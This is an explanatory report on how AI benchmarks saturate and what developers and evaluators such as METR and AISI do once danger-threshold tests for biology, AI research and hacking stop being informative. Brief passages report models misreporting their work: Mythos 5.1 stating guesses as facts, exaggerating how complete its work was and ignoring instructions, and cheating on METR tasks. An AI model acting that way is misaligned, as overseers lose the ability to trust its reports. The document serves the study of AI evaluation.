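Developers can use a saturated test to detect regressions, where a change makes a model or its harness worse at something it could do before. Anthropic moves tests with high pass rates into a set that it runs continuously for this purpose. If an agent normally passes 198 of 200 tasks and passes only 180 after an update, something has almost certainly gone wrong. A new fault is easy to see when the starting score is high because there are few chance failures to hide it.

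A regression test cannot show improvement, and near the ceiling even a large improvement looks small. A model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its failures but gained only one point. Anthropic describes how Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests had missed the model's gains on longer and more complex work. A regression test also cannot detect the loss of skills needed only for tasks harder than its own.

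### When to retire a benchmark

A benchmark can fail for one use and still work for another, so a rule for retiring it should name the use. A sensible rule would end a benchmark's use for ranking top models once the differences between their scores are within the margin of error, and its use as evidence of skill once an audit finds serious faults or contamination. Developers could still keep it as a regression test if it catches mistakes. But a saturated test for dangerous capabilities can no longer be used to rule out those capabilities in a model.

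San Joaquin and colleagues propose a more formal process for retiring benchmarks. Their grounds for retirement are saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, errors in the answer key, tasks that no longer matter, assumptions that no longer hold and words whose meanings have changed. They deliberately set no numerical limits. Whoever retires a benchmark should assess it, publish a notice that gives the reasons and explains how to interpret old scores, and tell its users. If the faults are limited, the makers can repair or remove the bad tasks and release a new version.

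Developers have little reason to start retiring a flawed benchmark themselves, because their own model may lead on it. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore let government bodies or industry groups retire a test, and let its makers appeal. The EU's AI Office, for example, could keep a list of retired tests for dangerous capabilities.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, would require every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers and any hidden requirements in the tests. Leaderboards would also have to report a second score on a cleaner set of tasks, where one exists. Readers could then have compared SWE-bench Verified scores with and without the 82 faulty tasks while the benchmark was still in use.

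Naming a replacement is harder than retiring the old test. In July 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues illustrated their process with a mock retirement notice for the original SWE-bench, in which they directed users to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified seven months later. Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable to this problem, because regulators often cannot update them as fast as the tests go out of date.

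## What do developers do when the tests for a danger threshold saturate?

When a test for a capability threshold saturates, the developer loses its evidence that the model is still below the threshold, whereas users of a saturated coding benchmark only lose a way to rank models.

The evidence that a model was below a danger threshold came from its failures on tests easier than the real task. In 2025, for example, Anthropic argued that a model that could not reliably carry out simulated network attacks could hardly help with real ones. A pass is harder to interpret, because a model too weak to be dangerous may also pass the easier test.

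Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 50% of the time. If the model passes,

chance of danger = (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 32%.

If it fails, the same calculation gives about 2%. Failing is therefore strong evidence that the model is harmless, while passing is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. If harmless models improve until they pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it.

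A test for a danger threshold can saturate long before scores approach the maximum. On the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026. The test can still rank better models, but nobody can use it to argue that a leading model knows less than an expert.

When the tests saturate, the developer can add safeguards without proof that the model is dangerous, or look for other evidence that it is not. Anthropic and OpenAI have done both.

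| Date | Model | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | High, biology | Below |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Help with known weapons | Safeguards added as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating AI research | Below, on the strength of a staff survey |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, hacking | Treated as High as a precaution |
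| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Automating AI research | Below, with less confidence than before |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Help with novel weapons | Below, but with extra safeguards |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Automating AI research | Below |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Fully autonomous hacking | Below, but with extra safeguards |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, hacking | Critical |
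| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automating AI research | Below, with uncertainty |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High, AI self-improvement | High |

### Biology

Models did worse than human experts on most biology benchmarks in early 2023, but clearly better on most of them by June 2025. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for Epoch AI, reviewed the biology tests of eight companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three benchmarks that companies reported most often, all but the virology test were already largely saturated.

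OpenAI and Anthropic drew different conclusions from results like these. In April 2025, OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as "reaching saturation", and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats, but still placed o3 below its High level.

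A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it then called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were meant for models that could help novices make known weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but it wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and called the step precautionary and provisional. In July OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and run code, as High in biology, while stating that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model belonged at that level.

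Precautionary safeguards can also block harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut biology blocks by about 85% on Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, because they stopped too many harmless requests. The company continued to block work that could also help an attacker, such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original filters blocked a lot of ordinary biology.

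A developer that takes precautions at one threshold still has to determine whether its models have reached the next. Anthropic now assumes that its best models can help with known weapons, but it still has to determine whether they can help with novel ones. A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

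Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again one model with two sets of safeguards, shows how the company now decides this. One test gives the model measurements for a set of RNA sequences, then has it predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones. The mark for notable ability was the 75th percentile of scores from 57 people at the leading edge of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 passed it on both parts, and in one of eight runs it predicted better than the best person. It also passed the mark on a test of predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly.

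Anthropic calls the skill in each of these tests "necessary but insufficient" for the design work it is worried about. So although a score below the marks would have helped show that the model had not crossed the threshold, a score above them does not show that it has. Anthropic did not conclude that it had, and relied instead on red teaming, in which experts try to plan an attack with the model's help and then rate how useful the model was.

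The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Reviewers complained that the model rarely had original ideas, made overly optimistic plans, and sometimes gave figures that turned out to be guesses.

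These ratings fit the threshold better than the RNA scores do, because they compare the model directly with top specialists. But they may be too low, because the experts mostly used an earlier version of the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that the same weaknesses were more pronounced in that version.

Another exercise in the same system card is harder to reconcile with a confident claim that the model is below the danger threshold. Five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists. Seven of nine participants said that the task would have been impossible without the model. The result suggests that the model closes much of the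 gap in expertise between generalists and specialists, although five teams are far too few to settle this and ordinary specialists are not world-leading experts.

Anthropic held its conclusion "with some uncertainty" and restricted the model's help with sensitive biology more tightly than it had for the weaker Claude Opus 5, so a mistake about the threshold would do less harm. It also plans to drop a biology test that its models have not saturated. In the test, models design DNA fragments to get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, and Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one virus out of ten. Anthropic no longer thinks the score shows whether the designs would work.

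The latest models have kept the same ratings. Anthropic keeps strong biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 and offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for access, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI rates both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, as High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

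### AI research

Anthropic could not rely on the same kind of precaution for AI research, because the people who would use a model to speed up that research are its own staff, and filters on the public version don't restrict them.

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 met a danger threshold: being able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Automated tests had helped Anthropic rule this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 saturated them. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model met the threshold. They said no, and Anthropic concluded that it did not.

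The survey made the threshold decision depend on the opinions of 16 employees instead of test scores. Their opinions had some value because these researchers knew the job in question and could account for failures that a short test would miss. But their company would have faced stricter requirements if they had said yes, and outsiders could not repeat the survey as they could rerun a benchmark.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every automated research task, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its system card. On one task, which measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code, it achieved a 399-fold speedup, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. The score had no fixed ceiling and could still distinguish between models, but it could no longer help show that a model was below the danger threshold, because Mythos Preview had already beaten the best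 human result. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet replace its researchers and that human advances explained the unusually fast progress. It was less confident in this judgement than it had been for any earlier model.

By September Anthropic had stopped running these tests. For Mythos 5.1 it relied most on its staff's experience of working with the model, and supported this with several measurements. When staff used the model, it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions.

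One was an index that combines many benchmarks into a single number. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, and Opus 5 scored 160.7. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the index cannot show that either model is better. Anthropic uses the index to look for changes in the pace of progress, and found a jump with Mythos Preview but no further acceleration since.

CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, is closer to the job itself. It gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date, and the model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below Opus 5. Anthropic is still using a low score to rule out the capability, but on a harder test, and this will work only until a model reaches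 85%.

Anthropic also tracks how much AI is speeding up its research overall, and saw no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. This evidence is the most directly relevant to the threshold, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. The public version of Anthropic's risk report omits many of the indicators, and Anthropic says these indicators lag behind events. METR tested the model before release and also thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. However, METR relied heavily on information from Anthropic, and it did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed any particular threshold.

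The threshold had also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. The question in February's staff survey was about replacing an entry-level researcher. To meet the September threshold, a model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate progress. A model that could do a junior researcher's job but not a senior one's would have met February's condition but not September's condition on replacing staff. The two "below" decisions therefore mean different things and do not form a continuous record of safety.

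In November, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below the AI-research threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing a day later, but the filing concerned future models, so it does not contradict the rating. Still, someone who read only the system card would have had a poor idea of how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

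OpenAI still has tests for its High threshold in AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on them, and OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level and GPT-6.2 Sol below it.

### Hacking

OpenAI also began applying its safeguards for High hacking ability as a precaution. In February 2026 it applied them to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It then extended them to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model.

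In April Anthropic went further and held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes "a striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks.

Some observers doubted that Mythos Preview was special, because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good at hacking. Epoch AI attributed part of the confusion to saturation. Scores were already close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models, so those benchmarks could not show how much better Mythos Preview was at turning flaws into working attacks. Some of the results also came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Anyone who judged the restriction by those scores would have thought it unnecessary.

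David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He called the benchmarks "useless" and said they covered only the fundamentals and were far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin has an interest in this view because it sells more realistic attack testing, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports it.

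OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes ExploitBench as saturated. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the stronger evidence for the Critical finding came from expert-led attacks on a real browser and operating system, in which Astra exploited previously unknown flaws.

A developer can test a model's hacking ability by having it carry out a real attack on the developer's own machines. Nobody can responsibly build a biological weapon to check whether a model's advice was good, so a high score on a biology test stays ambiguous for much longer than a high score on a hacking test.

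Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on the same day that OpenAI declared Astra Critical, and placed the model in the lower of two hacking tiers. The upper tier is for models that can run whole operations on their own and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to that tier but had not yet shown a novel offensive capability. On ExploitBench, the model averaged 11.8 of the 16 signs of progress per attempt. That figure does not show how far it was behind Astra, because OpenAI combined the signs from five attempts, while Anthropic averaged over single attempts.

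The two ratings are as hard to compare as the scores, because each company wrote its own threshold. They had less practical effect than they might have, because both companies restricted hacking regardless of the rating. Anthropic blocked offensive hacking in the public version, and on most of its products it passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical. The GPT-6.2 system card has a section on tests for Critical hacking ability but none for High, which suggests that OpenAI no longer questions whether the models reach High.

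### Do the results support the conclusions?

Critics argued in 2025 that the companies' reports mostly did not support their claims of safety. Companies would report high scores, then state that the model was below the threshold without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI argued that its models had low hacking ability because they did not succeed often enough on professional-level challenges, yet its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them. The company did not say what score would have been enough. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon, but did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

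With Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one set of biology questions was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capability. With Claude 4, it reported results on the same questions without repeating the warning. It placed Claude Sonnet 4 below the biology threshold, but readers could not tell which of the many tests it based this on.

The critics also thought the scores were too low. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 in METR's testing, although Anthropic cautioned that the figures were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 when it allowed for several attempts.

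This criticism is strongest when a developer rules out a dangerous capability. If a model beats experts on three of four tests and nearly saturates the fourth, a developer who calls it safe needs to name the skill the model still lacks and give evidence for that. Failing to do so does not show that the developer's conclusion was wrong.

Ho and Berg argue that high biology scores can make a model look more dangerous than it is. One benchmark requires the model to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another resembles a science quiz. None of the companies' written tests measures manual skill, and they barely cover how an attacker would get access to a well-equipped laboratory.

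Some of the scores that would count as dangerous were also unclear. For Opus 4, Anthropic set one at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so people using the model would have needed 125% to reach it. Ho and Berg point out that this makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not say whether they can.

They concluded that low scores are reassuring but high scores are highly ambiguous. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought nobody could rule it out, so they judged Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 largely justified. This is consistent with the other criticism, since saturated tests are a weak basis for declaring a model either dangerous or safe.

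Developers can exploit that ambiguity. In September 2026 Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1, without its safeguards, could run a campaign to influence public opinion. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are good, but if a developer treats low scores as evidence that the model is safe and high scores as evidence that the test is poor, no score can count as a warning. A developer that treats a test this way should have other evidence ready for when models begin to pass it.

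### The case for judgement

The developers' best reply is that no single test could settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic argues that automated biology tests are necessary but not sufficient. The tests are short, and their designers choose tasks that bring out particular abilities, while a real weapons programme would take many steps and fail at many of them. It makes sense to weigh the scores against the opinions of experts who have spent time working with the model.

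The companies can also point out that they applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex while still unsure whether the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that once the right safeguards are in place, it may spend less time on that question. This is sensible, since the answer would make little difference.

This reply works well for biology and hacking, where a developer can put filters on the public version and relax them later. It is much weaker when a developer decides not to act. OpenAI gave o3 no High-level biology safeguards, and because of Anthropic's judgement on AI research, Mythos 5.1 was not subject to any measures that a positive finding would have required. In these cases, no extra safeguards are in place if the judgement is wrong.

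Outsiders also need some way to check a developer's judgement if they are to trust it. For CoBench, Anthropic has named 85% as the mark at which a score would count against its own conclusion. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses in biology also helps, because experts can check whether the next model still has them. The measures of research speed are redacted, so outsiders can't make a similar check, even though these measures bear on the threshold that Anthropic has since declared met.

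## Can longer and harder tests keep up?

A developer whose tests have saturated can write harder ones. METR did this for its time-horizon suite in January and November 2026. Its experience shows what longer tasks cost and how soon models catch up with them.

### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the suite it used until November, the shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (This kind of average reduces the effect of one very slow attempt.)

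METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematics puzzles, writes the curve in a convenient form. With p as the chance of success, t as the time a person needs and H as the 50% time horizon, it is

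ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H ÷ t).

The left side is the log-odds of success, in units called logits. It equals zero when success and failure are equally likely, which happens when t equals H. The slope, β, is the number of logits the model loses each time the task takes a person twice as long. METR chooses the values of H and β that best match the model's results.

For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, meaning its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. On a 32-hour task, its log-odds are −0.6, which is about a 35% chance of success. An 80% chance is odds of four to one, or log-odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the task length has to halve 1.39 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.31 times from 16 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore 16 ÷ 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours, and the model can still fail one in five attempts at tasks that take a person about that long.

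The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR points out that this curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends independently, and a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. If the model in the example improved to a 50% horizon of 20 hours but its slope fell to 0.45, its 80% horizon would drop to 2.4 hours. This could happen even if the model had become no worse at three-hour tasks, because the curve would have flattened to fit the new successes on harder ones. The success rate on tasks of about three hours is a better measure of reliability at that length.

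### Why too few failures make the estimate unstable

METR needs failures as well as successes to fit its curve. When a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time is beyond the longest tasks in the test, so METR has to extend the curve past its data.

As a simplified case, suppose the hardest tasks in a suite are ten that each take a person 16 hours, the model tries each one once, and the results on shorter tasks have already determined the slope.

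| 16-hour tasks passed | 50% horizon with a slope of 0.6 | 50% horizon with a slope of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 26 hours | 22 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 79 hours | 47 hours |
| 9 of 10 | About 200 hours | 87 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No finite estimate | No finite estimate |

With the lower slope, the sixth success adds 10 hours to the estimate and the ninth adds more than 120. The slope makes no difference in the first row, but in the fourth it changes the estimate by more than a factor of two. The slope is also uncertain, because METR has to infer it from how quickly success falls off on long tasks, and a model that rarely fails provides little evidence of this decline.

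### How long the larger suite lasted

METR's original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the version that replaced it in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

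The larger suite made the estimates more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also changed: GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, and the doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An evaluator who extends a test therefore has to rerun the older models before drawing a trend, and some of them may no longer be available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

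Three weeks after the new suite came out, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains the uncertainty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the data that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, leaving only five that it never solved.

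With so few failures, a single task could change the result. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. His colleague David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

Choices in the analysis also mattered more than before. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. This probably explains why later accounts give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours instead of 14.5. Decisions about how to treat cheating can have an even larger effect, and roughly halved METR's figure for GPT-5.4.

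| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows give METR's January figures, from before the correction. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

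The true value for Mythos Preview could be above 55 hours, the upper end of its interval. METR's bootstrapping only resamples the tasks in the suite, so no sample can include a harder one. The interval therefore doesn't measure how the model would do on work that takes a person a month.

### The November update

METR published results from harder tests on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence about how far public models could speed up AI research. The updated suite added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended.

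*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon was 16 hours when Mythos Preview appeared in April, doubling at that rate would bring it to about 42 hours by September, which is consistent with the new figure. This check is rough because the April figure was a minimum.

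The longer tasks gave METR a usable measurement again, but only after about six months in which its suite could not reliably measure the best models. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a test whose longest tasks are four times as long as before stays useful only about seven months longer. To gain two years, METR would need tasks about 100 times as long.

Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

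These results bear directly on whether a model could replace AI researchers, who have to decide which experiments are worth running. The results are also harder to dismiss than a low score on a short coding test. However, a task on which every model scores zero can't rank the models any better than one they all pass, and these METR tests won't show much about the rate of progress until some models begin to succeed. Grading the answers also takes skilled staff, whose standards may differ from those of another organisation.

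### What a month-long task would cost

People's time is a large part of the cost of a longer suite. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, at a minimum rate of $50 an hour. He doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for such work, because some would have to leave their jobs.

The full price would be higher. METR pays $50 to $100 an hour plus performance bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR typically collects about four attempts per task. Four people who each spent 160 hours and earned a bonus would cost between $48,000 and $160,000, and 20 such tasks would cost from about $1 million to $3.2 million. A large AI company could easily pay this, but it would be a serious expense for a non-profit. Using estimates instead would save the money but weaken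 the connection to real human work that makes the measure easy to understand.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this problem gets worse as models improve. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000 to make. Human attempts alone could now cost more than that for a few month-long tasks.

Money would not solve every difficulty with longer tasks. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so it would not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at once. Cotra suspects that most very long projects can partly be split up in this way. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but a team can, and often should, divide up a month-long software project.

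An agent that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size if every long project could be split neatly into such tasks. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needed to understand the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. This would account for projects that would take one person a long time but that a team could split up and finish quickly, although timing whole teams would presumably cost far more than timing individuals.

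### The same problem in hacking tests

AISI has run into the same limit with its short hacking tasks. It has timed experts on just over a third of them and uses estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human completion times for those six.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on these tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. Then GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up permanently, partly because its tasks were too short to measure the two models properly.

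Without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI could no longer calculate a horizon. Such a cap is an easy way to keep a test useful for longer, but even with it, Mythos Preview passed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

AISI's harder tests were its two simulated attacks on whole networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. These results still leave room to measure improvement, but not much. AISI is building new simulations and adding defenders that respond to the attack, which should make the tests harder and more realistic.

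### Which statistical objections matter

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data.

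The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a task that took a person half an hour was often not much harder for an AI model than one that took a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether their curves could predict results they had not been fitted to. They divided the tasks into five groups of related tasks and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves did better than the standard method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the objection affects estimates of past progress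 more than current estimates.

They also found that repeated runs carry less information than the standard fit assumes. If task length alone determined a model's chance of success, all its runs on a task should have agreed in about 60% of cases, but they agreed in 83%.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their more important warning is that the line may not stay straight for tasks longer than those in the current range. If Cotra is right that month-long projects break down into shorter pieces, the line might flatten again, and horizons could then jump from a week to several months with little real gain in ability. METR would have to check for this each time it adds longer tasks to the suite, and could use the same kind of plot.

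METR also treats the human times as exact, although they often rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which made the intervals for models' horizons 14% wider. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon might really be between 7 and 37 hours. However, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

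If every human time is too low by the same factor, every horizon is too low by that factor too, so the trend line shifts up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could distort the doubling time. For instance, METR may have assigned its best people to its hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

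It isn't clear whether the times are too short or too long overall. METR rewards people for finishing quickly, which pushes the times down, and leaving out failed attempts lowers them further. Counting those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably longer than a professional would take at work, because the people it hires don't know the project. A 16-hour task in the suite is best understood as one that takes a capable newcomer 16 hours.

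Forecasts deserve more caution than past trends. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found four reasonable models of progress that fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, which is another reason not to base a safety decision on them.

The claim that horizons on this kind of task have doubled every few months holds up best against these objections. It has some support from outside METR, since AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months on hacking tasks is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results. Agreement between METR's first two suites is weaker evidence because, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes, they share 155 tasks and are not independent replications.

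The trend is also based on tidy tasks. METR rates its tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as unclear goals. The average task has only 3.2 of them, and none has more than eight. The weak results on judgement tasks suggest that the trend for messier work could look quite different.

### Other kinds of harder test

Evaluators have other options besides paying people to work on longer tasks. The table gives a rough comparison.

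| Approach | Main cost | Speed | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer timed tasks | Weeks of skilled people's time | Slow | When models pass the longest tasks |
| Regularly refreshed questions | Writing and checking new questions | Fast, if they resemble the old ones | When models master that level of difficulty |
| Very long software tasks with exact specifications | Computing power for long runs | Fairly fast, if nobody times a person | When models can build nearly anything that is fully specified |
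| Unsolved problems | Experts' time to check answers | The problems already exist, but success is unpredictable | Each problem works only once |
| Indices that link benchmarks | Little, if others publish the scores | Fast | When the hardest benchmarks in the index saturate |

Refreshing a test with new questions protects it against leaked answers but does not make it harder, so a model that has mastered the skill will pass the new questions too. LiveBench is regularly updated, yet its top five models were within about one percentage point of one another. To keep up, evaluators would have to raise the difficulty at each update, which would make updates slower and more expensive and prevent comparison with earlier scores.

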